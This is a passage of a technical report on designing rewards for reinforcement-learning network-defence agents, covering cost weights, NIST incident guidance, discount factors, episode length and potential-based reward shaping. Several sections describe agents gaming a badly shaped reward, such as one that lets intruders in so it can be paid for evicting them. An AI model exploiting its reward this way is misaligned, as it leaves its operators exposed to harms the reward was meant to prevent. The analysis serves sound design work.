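Lee and colleagues tested the rule on traffic from a simulated military network, used in a 1998 evaluation by the US defence research agency DARPA. Ignoring every attack would have lost 38,256 points, and perfect detection with their rule would have lost 24,046. Six versions of their system lost between 24,646 and 25,776 points with the rule, and between 27,105 and 28,255 when they responded to every alert. Scans are the only attacks in the table that lose more points when answered than when ignored, so the whole reduction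 comes from leaving apparent scans alone. The experiment shows that taking losses into account can help even an accurate detector, but it is not evidence that the point values were right, because Lee and colleagues supplied them.

Damage and response costs are hard to put on a common scale. One suggested method is to start by deciding when the system should not respond. If it should not respond to scans, and a scan does 2 points of damage, then the cost of responding to a scan must be more than 2, say 20. The designer can then set the other response costs in proportion.

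This method is attractive because security staff can more easily say whether they want to respond to scans than what a response is worth. But a single decision is consistent with a wide range of response costs. If all the response costs in the table rose in proportion until the one for a fast scan reached 20, each would exceed the damage the response prevents, and the system would only write logs. The system will respond to every attack except scans if the designer multiplies the published response costs by anything between about 0.4 and 1.25. Several decisions of this kind narrow the range to roughly a factor of three, which is probably better than most guesses.

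### Costs in money

Lee and colleagues contrast their problem with credit card fraud, where the loss and the cost of an investigation are both in dollars. If a suspicious purchase is worth less than it costs to investigate, the card company lets it through. They cite earlier work on risk analysis, which found that pricing everything in computer security usually gives misleading results, and recommend estimating only relative sizes.

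For outages, this seems too pessimistic. In the order-system example, the 9,000 an hour might consist of 2,000 in wages for forty idle employees and 7,000 in lost orders. The company has probably had several outages before, so it can check both figures against them. The estimate will still be rough, because some customers will order later and some staff will find other work. The true cost could be half as much, which would halve the threshold to 1.5%. That is a tolerable error.

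The penalty for each hour of downtime also has to depend on how long the outage has already lasted. A hospital ward may cope for an hour with paper records and be in serious trouble after ten, but a weighted sum with a fixed hourly weight penalizes the tenth hour no more than the first. O'Driscoll and colleagues give a related warning that the relationship between objectives may not be linear, in which case an agent trained on a weighted sum learns a poor policy.

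Breaches are much harder to price because serious ones are rare and their costs vary enormously. Suppose that out of 100 breaches at similar companies, 99 cost 100,000 each and one costs 50.1 million. The average is 600,000, which gives the 3% threshold. A company that has seen only a handful of these breaches will probably have seen only ones that cost 100,000. Even with careful accounting, it will estimate the cost at 100,000 and wait until the probability reaches 18% instead of 3%.

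The average may not be the right figure either. A loss of 50.1 million could bankrupt the company, and its owners might reasonably pay more than one hundredth of that sum per breach to avoid it. A designer can account for this by giving breaches a higher weight, but the weight then reflects an attitude to risk rather than an estimate that anyone can check against data.

Company accounts also leave out most of the harm to other people. When an intruder steals customer records, the company bears the cost of the investigation, legal advice and lost business, while the customers deal with the fraud. If the customers lose another 2.4 million, the full cost of the breach is 3 million and the threshold should fall from 3% to 0.6%. Outages can harm outsiders too. If the order system supplies pharmacies, and a two-hour outage costs them and their patients 72,000, the full cost of isolating the system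 is 90,000. Counting both harms brings the threshold back to 3%, but counting only one would set the agent's threshold for acting five times too low or too high.

### Priorities from incident guidance and from the mission

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance for people who handle security incidents. The second revision of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, from 2012, lists six criteria for choosing how to contain an incident:

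- potential damage to resources and theft of them
- the need to preserve evidence
- the availability of services, including those for outside parties
- the time and resources that the measure requires
- how effective it is, for instance whether it contains the incident fully or only in part
- how long it is meant to last, from an emergency fix of a few hours to a permanent one.

This is a good checklist for a reward function. In the order-system example, damage and theft are weighed against availability, effectiveness raised the threshold to 6%, and duration determines the length of the outage. The reward functions of CAGE 2, CAGE 4 and Yawning Titan have no published term for preserving evidence, so nothing in the reward discourages an agent trained on them from a restore that would erase the intruder's traces.

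The third revision, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), omits the list from its response recommendations. NIST now suggests that organisations choose their own risk factors, such as how critical the machine is, the effect on its functions, the effect on data, how far the attack has progressed, who the attacker is and how easily the organisation can recover. It keeps the point about duration. It also advises organisations to consider, before starting a recovery, how much disruption it would cause. The stage of the attack is a valuable addition because CAGE 2 has no direct penalty for how close the attacker is to its target.

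Neither revision has any weights. The 2012 guide does grade incidents, and its grades for the loss of function are the closest thing to a scale:

| Grade | Effect on the organisation |
|---|---|
| None | All services still work for all users |
| Low | All critical services still work, less efficiently |
| Medium | Some users have lost a critical service |
| High | No users can use some of the critical services |

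A designer could turn the last three grades into penalties of 1, 2 and 3, or of 1, 10 and 100. Both sets follow the guide's order. With the first, the agent would accept one outage at the highest grade to avoid four periods of reduced efficiency. With the second, it would accept up to ninety-nine such periods to avoid the outage. The guide does not rank types of data loss, however. It lists privacy breaches, breaches of proprietary information and losses of integrity as separate categories, and an incident can belong to several of them.

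According to the NIST guide, an organisation cannot recover stolen data once an intruder has posted it publicly, and a long response then makes little sense unless it helps to prevent a similar incident. A reward function's penalty for an intruder's access should therefore depend on what the intruder has already taken. Isolating a server is worth much more before the theft than after it, at least if the server holds nothing else of value.

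An organisation's mission is another source of priorities. In CAGE 4's published table, the penalty for interrupted work rises tenfold when the mission in that part of the network begins. Missions are useful for setting priorities because someone usually has the authority to rank them. A military commander can decide that network A comes before network B today, and a company's management can decide that payroll comes first at the end of the month. Deciding how much more one mission should count is harder, and the commander may have no opinion on whether the factor should be three or ten. Rankings also go out of date quickly, so an agent with last month's priorities may protect the wrong machines.

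Even researchers can have reasons for ranking penalties without having reasons for their exact sizes. In their simplified Yawning Titan reward, Bates and colleagues set a penalty of 0.5 for a restore and 0.25 for a decoy, but their reasoning supported only making the decoy penalty smaller. They describe the decoy penalty as arbitrary, and 0.01 would have fit their reasoning equally well.

### Who should set the weights

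In practice, the programmer who writes the reward function sets the weights, but someone else usually has to explain any resulting outage. O'Driscoll and colleagues object that setting the weights this way fixes the trade-off before training and gives the agent's users no way to change it. Their example is an agent that learns to prioritise defending a server and restores it so readily that users lose access to it.

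The weights could instead come from the people responsible for the network, though they are likely to disagree. Security staff answer for breaches and operations staff for outages, so each group has a reason to take its own problem more seriously. Suppose the head of security puts the cost of a breach at 3 million and an outage at 4,500, while the head of operations puts them at 150,000 and 90,000. In the table of thresholds for the order system, the head of security's figures lead to isolation at a probability of 0.15%, and the head of operations' figures only at 60%.

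The two managers could compromise in several ways, and these can give different thresholds. Averaging their estimates of each loss gives a threshold of 3%, while averaging their thresholds gives 30%. Both methods sound fair, but the second would leave the system running in many cases where the first would isolate it.

The decision therefore seems to belong to someone who answers for both kinds of loss, such as the head of the business unit that depends on the server. This is consistent with the 2012 guide, in which NIST advised organisations to define acceptable risks and base their containment strategies on them. NIST also argued that an organisation is best placed to quantify the effect of its own incidents. Security and operations staff should still supply the estimates. Leaving the decision to the business unit doesn't protect customers and other outsiders, whose losses do not appear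 in its accounts. For those losses to count, a law, a contract or a regulator will probably have to make the company pay for them.

Whoever sets the weights will need to revise them. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the cost analysis periodically, because an organisation's assets and policies change. The costs were easy to change in their system because they were in a separate module that acted on the classifier's reports, so nothing had to be retrained. A reinforcement-learning agent has no such module, because training builds the weights into its policy. A company that wants to count outages twice as heavily has to train a new agent, unless it uses a method that lets users choose the weights after training. The problem is harder for a vendor that trains one agent for many customers, each of which would need its own weights.

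### Whether anyone can check the weights

Nobody can prove that a set of weights is correct, since part of what they express is preference. An auditor can still find weights that nobody would defend. The simplest way is to convert them into a familiar unit and show the result to the people who run the network. Suppose a restore in CAGE 2 stands for the two-hour outage in the example, which cost 18,000. The other penalties then have these prices:

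| Event in CAGE 2 | Penalty | Implied price |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring any machine | 1 | 18,000 |
| Intruder in control of an enterprise machine, per step | 1 | 18,000 |
| Intruder in control of a staff computer, per step | 0.1 | 1,800 |
| One disruption of the operational server | 10 | 180,000 |

If a step lasts one minute, an intruder who spends an hour on an enterprise machine costs 1.08 million, six times as much as a disruption of the company's most critical service. Rebuilding one employee's computer costs as much as two hours of downtime for the order system. An operations manager could reject both prices without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. CAGE 2 is a research competition, and its designers did not claim that the penalties represented money, but a company that trained an agent on them would be weighing its losses at these rates.

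An auditor can also test how much the uncertainty about weights affects the decision. The nine thresholds for the order system run from 0.15% to 60%, but if the estimated probability of a breach is 20%, isolating the system is right in eight of the nine cases. At 1% it is right in only three, so the company has to decide which cost estimates it believes. When all plausible weights lead to the same action, the company doesn't need to settle on one set. An agent could refer the other cases to a person. NIST allows for this kind of division in its 2025 guidance, where it suggests automating some containment actions, such as moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, and letting staff choose others.

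An agent may not behave as its written weights imply, however, because it may have learned badly or may misjudge the probability of an intrusion. If its documentation implies that it isolates servers at a 3% probability of compromise, but it actually does so at 0.5%, users will suffer more frequent outages than the documentation implies. An auditor would have to measure the agent's actual threshold by running it in a simulator where the true state of each machine is known and recording how often the machines it isolates were compromised.

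## How the reward weighs future security against present security

The weights in a reward function set how much one kind of loss counts relative to another. A designer also has to set how much a loss now counts relative to the same loss later, because most defensive actions cause some loss immediately and prevent harm later. This depends on three settings: the discount factor, the length of the episode, and the value given to the state of the network at the final step. Any of them can determine whether an agent restores a machine.

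### The discount factor and the effective horizon

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives a loss $k$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^k$. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. The horizon is 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 10 steps when it is 0.9. Losses beyond the horizon still count, but they carry only a little over a third of the total weight. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ behaves as if the network had a 1% chance at every step of shutting down for good, with no further losses after that.

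Take CAGE 2's penalties of 0.1 per step for an intruder on a staff computer and 1 for restoring it. Suppose that a restore works at once and the intruder does not come back. If the agent leaves the intruder alone for ever, the loss is

$$0.1 + 0.1\gamma + 0.1\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-\gamma}$$

This is greater than 1 only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.9, so an agent with a lower discount factor never restores the computer. Now suppose the intruder also has an even chance of disrupting the main server 20 steps later, at a loss of 10 points. That adds $0.5 \times 10 \times \gamma^{20}$:

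| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Intruder left on the computer | Later attack on the server | Total loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 10.0 | 4.1 | 14.1 |

The threat to the server lowers the break-even discount factor from 0.9 to about 0.86. An agent with $\gamma = 0.8$ still leaves the intruder alone, although the expected penalty from the attack is five times the penalty for the restore.

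Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the total penalty for ignoring a compromised staff computer ten times as large, as would raising the per-step penalty from 0.1 to 1. The penalty for restoring the computer stays the same because the agent receives it immediately. An auditor who checks only the weights could therefore misjudge by a factor of ten how the agent trades intrusions against outages.

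### How the end of an episode affects decisions

Without discounting, a restore carries the same penalty as ten steps with an intruder on a staff computer, so restoring in the last ten steps of an episode does not increase the total reward. The later attack on the server does not affect that total if fewer than 20 steps remain.

The organisers of CAGE 2 evaluated agents over 30, 50 and 100 steps. With the numbers in the example, these lengths have the following effects:

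| Episode length | Share of steps in which restoring for the computer's own sake does not pay | Last step at which a new intruder can still reach the server in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33% | 10 |
| 50 | 20% | 30 |
| 100 | 10% | 80 |

An agent can exploit the ending only if it can tell that the ending is near. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2024) describes the standard observation in CAGE 2 as a string of 52 bits, four for each machine, which encode recent activity and the intruder's level of access. The observation doesn't include the time step, so an agent that relies on it alone has to use the same rule throughout the episode, and the cut-off affects its behaviour from the start. If intrusions are equally likely at every step and last until the end, a restore saves 1.55 points on average in a 30-step episode and 5.05 in a 100-step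 one. The agent should then restore a staff computer when it is at least 65% sure of an intrusion in the shorter episode, and at least 20% sure in the longer one.

Episode length can also change which agent looks best. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) lists the scores of 17 agents from the competition. Dividing the midpoint of each confidence interval by the number of steps gives the average loss per step. The "direct" attacker knows the network and heads straight for the operational server, while the "exploring" attacker tries to take over every machine in a subnet before moving on.

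| Agent and attacker | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, direct attacker | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.138 |
| Agent 2, direct attacker | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.114 |
| Agent 10, exploring attacker | 0.268 | 0.258 | 0.229 |
| Agent 14, exploring attacker | 0.305 | 0.446 | 0.577 |

Agents 1 and 2 tie over 30 steps, but Agent 2 loses 17% less over 100. Agent 14 looks only slightly worse than Agent 10 over 30 steps but loses two and a half times as much over 100. A company that ran only the 30-step test would have had little warning of this. Even 100 steps may be too few, since Agent 14's losses per step were still rising.

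Designers can reduce these effects by giving the final state a value. If the agent loses one extra point for every staff computer that an intruder still holds at the end, restoring is worthwhile even in the last step. A more principled penalty is the loss that the intruder would have gone on to cause, which is 10 points in the example with $\gamma = 0.99$. But if the penalty is that large, the agent also has an incentive to restore any staff computer that it estimates has more than a 10% chance of being compromised just before the end.

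The learning algorithm offers another solution. Many algorithms estimate the future return from each situation. When an episode stops only because time has run out, the algorithm can add its estimate for the last situation instead of counting the future as zero. This suits CAGE 2, which has no defined final state, as Nyberg and Johnson point out. However, the estimate is only as good as the training behind it. Nyberg and Johnson trained their agents on 50-step episodes because this is long enough for an unopposed exploring attacker to reach the operational server. That seems a sensible minimum, since in a shorter episode the agent might never experience the main loss it is supposed to prevent.

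Ending an episode as soon as the defender has blocked the attack creates a different problem when all rewards are penalties. The defender could cut off half the network to stop the attacker and receive no penalty for the outage after the episode ends. *The MAL Simulator*, a 2026 paper on a gym built from attack graphs, avoids this by setting a minimum episode length. It reports training episodes of 120 to 300 steps, and the defender has to keep making decisions until step 120 even if the attacker has no moves left. The paper explains that a defender has to maintain the network for a set time, however quickly it deals with the attack.

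### Average reward for a defence that never ends

Because network defence has no natural end, designers can drop both the discount factor and the final step and have the agent maximise its average reward per step over an unlimited time:

$$\rho = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Whether restoring is worthwhile then depends on how often intruders return. Suppose a new intruder takes over the staff computer 50 steps after each restore. An agent that always restores at once loses 1 point every 50 steps, or 0.02 per step, compared with 0.1 per step for an agent that never restores. Restoring is better as long as intruders stay away for more than ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted agent would have no reason to restore, although doing so would cut its long-run losses by four fifths.

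Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, use this approach for a web service that runs as identical copies on several machines. A controller on each machine estimates the probability of a compromise from security alerts. At every step it either waits or recovers the machine by replacing the software container in which the copy runs. The costs are:

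| State of the machine | Wait | Recover |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 1 |
| Compromised | $\eta$ | 1 |

The weight $\eta$, which is at least 1, sets how much a step of intrusion counts relative to a recovery. The controller minimises the long-run average cost. Under fairly mild assumptions, Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy is to recover when the estimated probability of a compromise reaches a threshold, and otherwise wait. If $\eta$ is 1, waiting for one step never costs more than recovering, so recovery is worthwhile only because it protects later steps.

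They also consider systems that recover every machine on a fixed schedule. The threshold then rises as the next scheduled recovery approaches, because restoring a machine early gains little when it is about to get a clean copy anyway. This resembles the reluctance to restore at the end of a training episode, but here it makes sense because the scheduled recovery will remove the intruder, whereas the end of an episode does not. Without a schedule, the threshold stays constant, which suits an agent that runs indefinitely.

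In the numerical tests, the best methods for finding thresholds had an average cost of about 0.15 to 0.16 per step without scheduled recoveries, compared with 0.21 for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that did not exploit the threshold structure. With a scheduled recovery every five steps, the lowest average cost was 0.12. That figure apparently leaves out the cost of the scheduled recoveries, which should by themselves add 0.2 per step, so it does not show that scheduling frequent recoveries lowers the total cost.

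Average reward handles data loss badly, because any single loss shrinks to zero when divided by an unlimited number of steps. An agent that lets an intruder copy the whole customer database on the first day and then defends perfectly has the same average as one that never loses a file. Average reward suits recurring harms that the defender can repair, such as outages and infected machines. For a theft that nobody can undo, a discounted return with a long horizon seems better, perhaps alongside a separate limit on such losses.

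### How long a step lasts

A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, so the time it covers depends on the length of a step. The horizon is a little over eight minutes with the five-second steps that Du and Kiekintveld used on their network of real software, and about four days with one-hour steps.

A designer who shortens the steps must therefore rescale the discount factor as well as the weights. If each step becomes half as long, two new steps should discount as much as one old step, so the new factor is $\sqrt{\gamma}$. Per-step penalties should be about half as large, and one-off penalties should stay the same. An episode needs twice as many steps to cover the same time. The following table applies this to the staff computer, starting from $\gamma = 0.9$. The attack on the server, which was 20 steps away, is now 40 steps away.

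| What the designer adjusts | Discount factor | Penalty per step | Loss from ignoring the computer | Loss from the later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original steps | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Half-length steps, nothing adjusted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Half-length steps, penalty only | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Half-length steps, discount factor only | 0.949 | 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.61 |
| Half-length steps, both adjusted | 0.949 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

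Dividing the penalty by $1+\sqrt{\gamma}$ instead of 2 removes the small remaining difference. In the second row, the loss from ignoring the computer is correct, so checking only that figure would miss that the attack on the server has lost almost nine tenths of its weight. Any probabilities that the simulator applies at each step, such as the rate of false alarms, also need adjusting.

Even a carefully rescaled discount factor relies on the assumption that all steps last equally long. Hicks and colleagues point out that fixed episode lengths rely on the same assumption, and that it doesn't hold for real defensive actions. Scanning a machine, isolating it and restoring a service may take seconds, minutes or longer, and these actions can overlap with one another and with the attack. If a restore takes five steps but the algorithm counts it as a single decision, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ it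 gives whatever follows the restore a weight of 0.9 instead of the correct $0.9^5$, or 0.59. The restore then looks almost as quick as a one-step action, and if the simulator also adds up only one step of penalties, the agent learns to treat long outages as minor.

One remedy is the semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary and the discount depends on elapsed time. *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) weights a reward that arrives after time $\tau$ by $e^{-\gamma\tau}$. Here $\gamma$ is a rate, not a factor between 0 and 1, so a larger value makes the agent more short-sighted. At a rate of 0.01 per minute, a loss an hour away has a weight of 0.55, however many decisions the agent makes in that hour. Hicks and colleagues recommend modelling durations explicitly, as in R3ACE, a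 gym that works in continuous time, but they regard matching steps to real time as an open problem. R3ACE's developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

### Experiments with different discount factors

Two studies of simulated network defence varied the discount factor and reported the effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber System Defense under Dynamic Adversarial Uncertainties*, Dutta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) trained agents against attackers with three levels of skill and persistence. An attacker wins by reaching the last of seven stages, where it steals or encrypts data, or shuts down a machine. The defender wins if the attacker gives up after a set number of failures.

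Every version of an algorithm called A2C ended up winning 95% of episodes against the weakest attacker, whatever its discount factor. Against the second attacker, a discount factor of 0.8 won the largest share of episodes, and all the other values did poorly. It was also best against the strongest attacker, winning 80% of episodes after 200 rounds of training, each of 200 episodes.

An effective horizon of five steps seems short for an attack with seven stages, but it may have worked because the reward already contained a forecast. At every step, the agent lost points equal to the probability that the attacker would reach its goal, multiplied by the damage this would do. This form of reward shaping brings later losses forward, so the agent had less need to look ahead. Alternatively, higher discount factors may have made learning harder, because a return that covers more steps also contains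 more chance events. The share of wins does not include the ordinary work that the defender interrupted, so the experiment does not show how the discount factor affects uptime.

Zhou, Enoch and Kim (2022), in *Markov Decision Process For Automatic Cyber Defense*, varied the discount factor on a model of an eight-machine network with penalties for breaches, for patching and for blocking connections. The reward from the best solution rose almost linearly with the discount factor. It is unclear whether that reward was discounted, and if it was, the results for different discount factors are on different scales. Zhou and colleagues suggest a value between 0.8 and 0.9, arguing that immediate rewards still matter in some cases. Judged by the reward curve alone, a value close to 1 would be better, so the curve does not support the upper limit of 0.9.

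The two studies use similar discount factors, about 0.8, but this is weak evidence for using that value elsewhere. Neither study relates its time steps to minutes or hours, so the same factor could discount future harm at quite different rates in real time. For a real network, a designer would do better to derive the discount factor from the period over which the company wants to prevent harm.

### Measures that cost now and pay later

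Discounting affects preventive measures more than reactive ones. When an agent evicts a known intruder, it avoids losses that would have started immediately. When it patches a machine that nobody has attacked yet, it gives up some reward now, and any loss it prevents would have come much later.

The order system from the earlier example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that patching it requires a two-hour outage at a cost of 18,000, and that without the patch there is a 5% chance of a 600,000 breach in a month's time. The expected saving is 30,000, so the patch is worthwhile. With steps of one hour, the breach is 720 steps away:

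| Discount factor per hour | Weight of a loss in a month | Discounted saving | Patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0007 | 22 | No |
| 0.999 | 0.49 | 14,600 | No |
| 0.9999 | 0.93 | 27,900 | Yes |

The agent needs a discount factor above about 0.9993. For comparison, a company that discounts money at 10% a year has an hourly factor of about 0.99999. Values such as 0.99 may help an algorithm learn, but with hourly steps they discount the future more steeply than most finance directors would accept. Raising the factor is not enough if training episodes last 100 steps, because the breach would never occur during training.

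Zhou and colleagues first gave the program in their model the attacker's route, which starts with a move from the router to a particular machine. Blocking that connection incurs a penalty of 2.1 points and ends the attack. Patching a machine further along the route incurs 3.5 points, and the connection must still be blocked in the next step. At the model's discount factor of 0.9, that later block adds 1.89, for a total of 5.39. Letting the attack proceed incurs about 9.3. Patching is therefore better than doing nothing, but the low penalty for blocking makes patching unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues note that blocking an entry point may also shut out ordinary users, and that a higher penalty for it could make patching the better choice.

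When the attacker's route was withheld, the program had to block two entry points, with penalties of 2.1 and 4.3 points. Without discounting, the total is 6.4 in either order. With discounting, it is 5.97 if the smaller penalty comes first and 6.19 if the larger one does, so the program postpones the larger penalty only because later penalties count for less. This does no harm in the model because no attack arrives between the two moves. On a real network, an intruder could use the entry point the agent left until last.

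Decoys improve security after a shorter delay. CAGE 2 has no penalty for them, so the agent gives up only the step it takes to place one. Kiely and colleagues explain that the attacker usually needs at least two steps to discover that a decoy is fake. They found that Agent 1 devoted a larger share of its actions to decoys in short episodes and relied more on finding and removing the intruder in long ones. They suggest that the best strategy may change late in an episode.

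A simpler explanation is that the agent places a fixed number of decoys at the start and then stops. Placing twelve decoys would take up 40% of a 30-step episode but only 12% of a 100-step one. Agent 1 also matches Nyberg and Johnson's description of the winning entry, whose developers had fixed its use of decoys in advance. If it is the same agent, the difference probably did not come from anything it had learned about time.

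Watching an intruder before evicting them is the hardest case, because the harm continues in the meantime. Suppose the defender loses 1 point for each step an intruder spends on an enterprise machine. Watching for ten steps gives the defender an even chance of learning how the intruder got in, and that knowledge would prevent a 40-point loss from a second intrusion 100 steps from now. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, watching loses 9.6 points and prevents an expected loss of 7.3, so the agent should evict at once. With $\gamma = 0.999$, watching loses 10 points and prevents an expected loss of 18, so the agent should watch. If the episode ends before the second intrusion, watching always lowers the total reward.

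Huang and Zhu make watching the attacker more attractive by rewarding the defending agent for information as it arrives. The agent runs a honeynet, a set of fake machines that imitate the real network and hold nothing of value. For each fake machine the attacker visits, the agent can eject the attacker, only record what happens, or interact at a low or high level. More interaction tends to yield more intelligence but takes more resources to maintain, and the attacker may also use a fake machine to reach the real network. Huang and Zhu discount later rewards because intelligence ages and because a long visit reveals less and less that is new.

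In their simulated example, the best policy used intensive interaction only at the fake database, the attacker's main target. Over the long run, it kept the attacker in the honeynet with a probability of 91% and at the fake database with a probability of 41%. Huang and Zhu conclude that what the defender learns justifies a small risk to the real network. This conclusion depends on the value they assign to the information and on the assumption that the defender always knows where the attacker is. It also has limited relevance to the file server with forty users, where an intruder under observation would be copying real documents.

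## How often the reward is given: dense and sparse rewards

Huang and Zhu's honeynet agent receives a reward as soon as it obtains information, long before that information prevents a loss. Designers add early rewards like this because an agent that is rarely rewarded learns slowly.

A sparse reward is non-zero only in a few defined states, while a dense reward gives a graded signal at most steps. Suppose an intruder holds five machines, and the defending agent gets a point only at steps when no machine is compromised. Early in training, when the agent picks actions more or less at random, it may restore three of the machines and still receive zero, the same as if it had done nothing. With a dense reward that subtracts 1 for each compromised machine, the reward would rise from −5 to −2, so training could link the improvement to the restores. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, a 2025 paper on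 reinforcement learning in general, gives the same reason for adding rewards, which is that an agent needs many steps to observe any reward when rewards are sparse.

### How an added reward can change the best policy

Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, can go wrong. For example, suppose a network has three states: clean, intruder on a staff computer, and intruder on a server. The agent loses 1 point for each step that ends with an intruder on the staff computer and 10 points for each step that ends with one on the server. To help the agent learn, a designer adds a bonus of 3 points each time it evicts an intruder and returns the network to the clean state.

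With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that keeps the network clean for ever has a return of 0. Another agent leaves a known weakness open, lets an intruder onto the staff computer and evicts them one step later. It gets −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 points for each two-step round. Its return is about 8.9 if it repeats the round for ever, so a reward meant to reduce intrusions favours the agent that allows them.

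Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is a rough guess at how good the state is. When the network moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives an extra

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example, let the potential be 10 for the clean network, 6 with an intruder on the staff computer and 0 with an intruder on the server. The extra rewards are then:

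| Change in the network | Calculation | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays clean | 0.9 × 10 − 10 | −1 |
| Intruder takes the staff computer | 0.9 × 6 − 10 | −4.6 |
| Agent evicts the intruder from the staff computer | 0.9 × 10 − 6 | +3 |
| Intruder moves on to the server | 0.9 × 0 − 6 | −6 |
| Agent evicts the intruder from the server | 0.9 × 10 − 0 | +9 |

The agent still gets 3 points as soon as it evicts an intruder from the staff computer, but it has already lost 4.6 for letting the intruder in. Over one round, the extra rewards add up to −4.6 + 0.9 × 3 = −1.9. If the network stays clean for the same two steps, they add up to −1 + 0.9 × (−1), which is also −1.9. The two policies therefore differ only by the original 1-point penalty for the intrusion.

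This works for any path through any number of states. Each potential along the way enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign when the network reaches the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and both times with the same discount. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Single steps in a loop can still earn a lot of extra reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this is commonly misread to mean that a loop earns no extra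 reward at all. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score best.

Cyber gyms stop after a fixed number of steps, so $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish. If the example stops after two steps, an agent that finishes with a clean network gets 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 points more than one that finishes with an intruder on the server. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both give the remedy of setting the potential of every final state to zero. The shaping rewards on every two-step path from the clean network then add up to −10. Any value that the designer gives to the final state is part of the objective, and a leftover shaping term shouldn't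 determine its size.

### Hints and costs

Potentials can speed up learning, but they don't change which policy is best, so they can't be used to express a preference. A penalty for restoring a machine is meant to change the best policy, so it belongs in the reward itself. A bonus for evicting an intruder is usually meant only to guide learning, since the designer cares about the intrusion rather than the eviction.

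Published rewards mix costs and hints. Yawning Titan's 10-point penalty for isolating a node is a cost. Its reward of four times any reduction in a node's vulnerability looks like a hint. That reward would be close to a potential difference if the agent lost the same amount whenever the vulnerability rose again. A designer who separates costs from hints can rewrite the hints as potentials and then debate only the weights of the costs.

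Attempts to make every added reward harmless have had mixed success. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a method published in 2015 seemed to convert any reward into potential form, but other researchers showed in 2022 that the converted reward could still change the best policy. They proposed the cruder safeguard of shrinking the added rewards during training so that they no longer affect the policy by the end.

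Keeping the best policy the same also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it sooner. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping* notes that how fast the agent learns depends on the choice of potential. If the designer in the example mistakenly gave the highest potential to the state with an intruder on the server, the best policy would stay the same, but the agent would first learn to let the intruder through.

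### Potentials from earlier training

Writing a good potential by hand for a whole network is difficult. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) take the potential from agents they have already trained. They use double oracle, a method in which attacking and defending agents repeatedly learn the best response they can find to each other's existing policies. The resulting defenders have faced more than one fixed attack script, but the method takes a lot of computation because every response is a new training run.

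Each finished run produces a value function, which estimates the return from any given situation. Palmer and colleagues use the value functions of earlier responses as the potential for the next one. Suppose an earlier defender's value function assigns −2 to a clean network and −12 to one with a compromised enterprise server. With a discount factor of 0.99, a new defender that loses the server immediately gets an extra reward of about −9.9, so it doesn't have to discover the later losses for itself.

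If the estimates were exactly right, the total reward, including the extra, would average zero for the best action and less than zero for any other, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. Estimates made against old attackers will be partly wrong against a new one. These errors slow learning but do not change the best response, because the theorem also holds for incorrect potentials.

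Palmer and colleagues applied the method to CAGE 2 and CAGE 4. They also started new agents from pre-trained models, so any measurement of the benefit has to separate the effect of shaping from that of pre-training. The guarantee is weaker in CAGE 4 because five defenders act together. With several learners, shaping can lead the team to a different joint behaviour, but only to one it could also have reached without shaping.

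*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential. The potential changes throughout training, which the theory permits. The paper's convergence proofs cover only problems small enough to store every state's value in a table, and cyber gyms are far larger.

### When the agent cannot see the state

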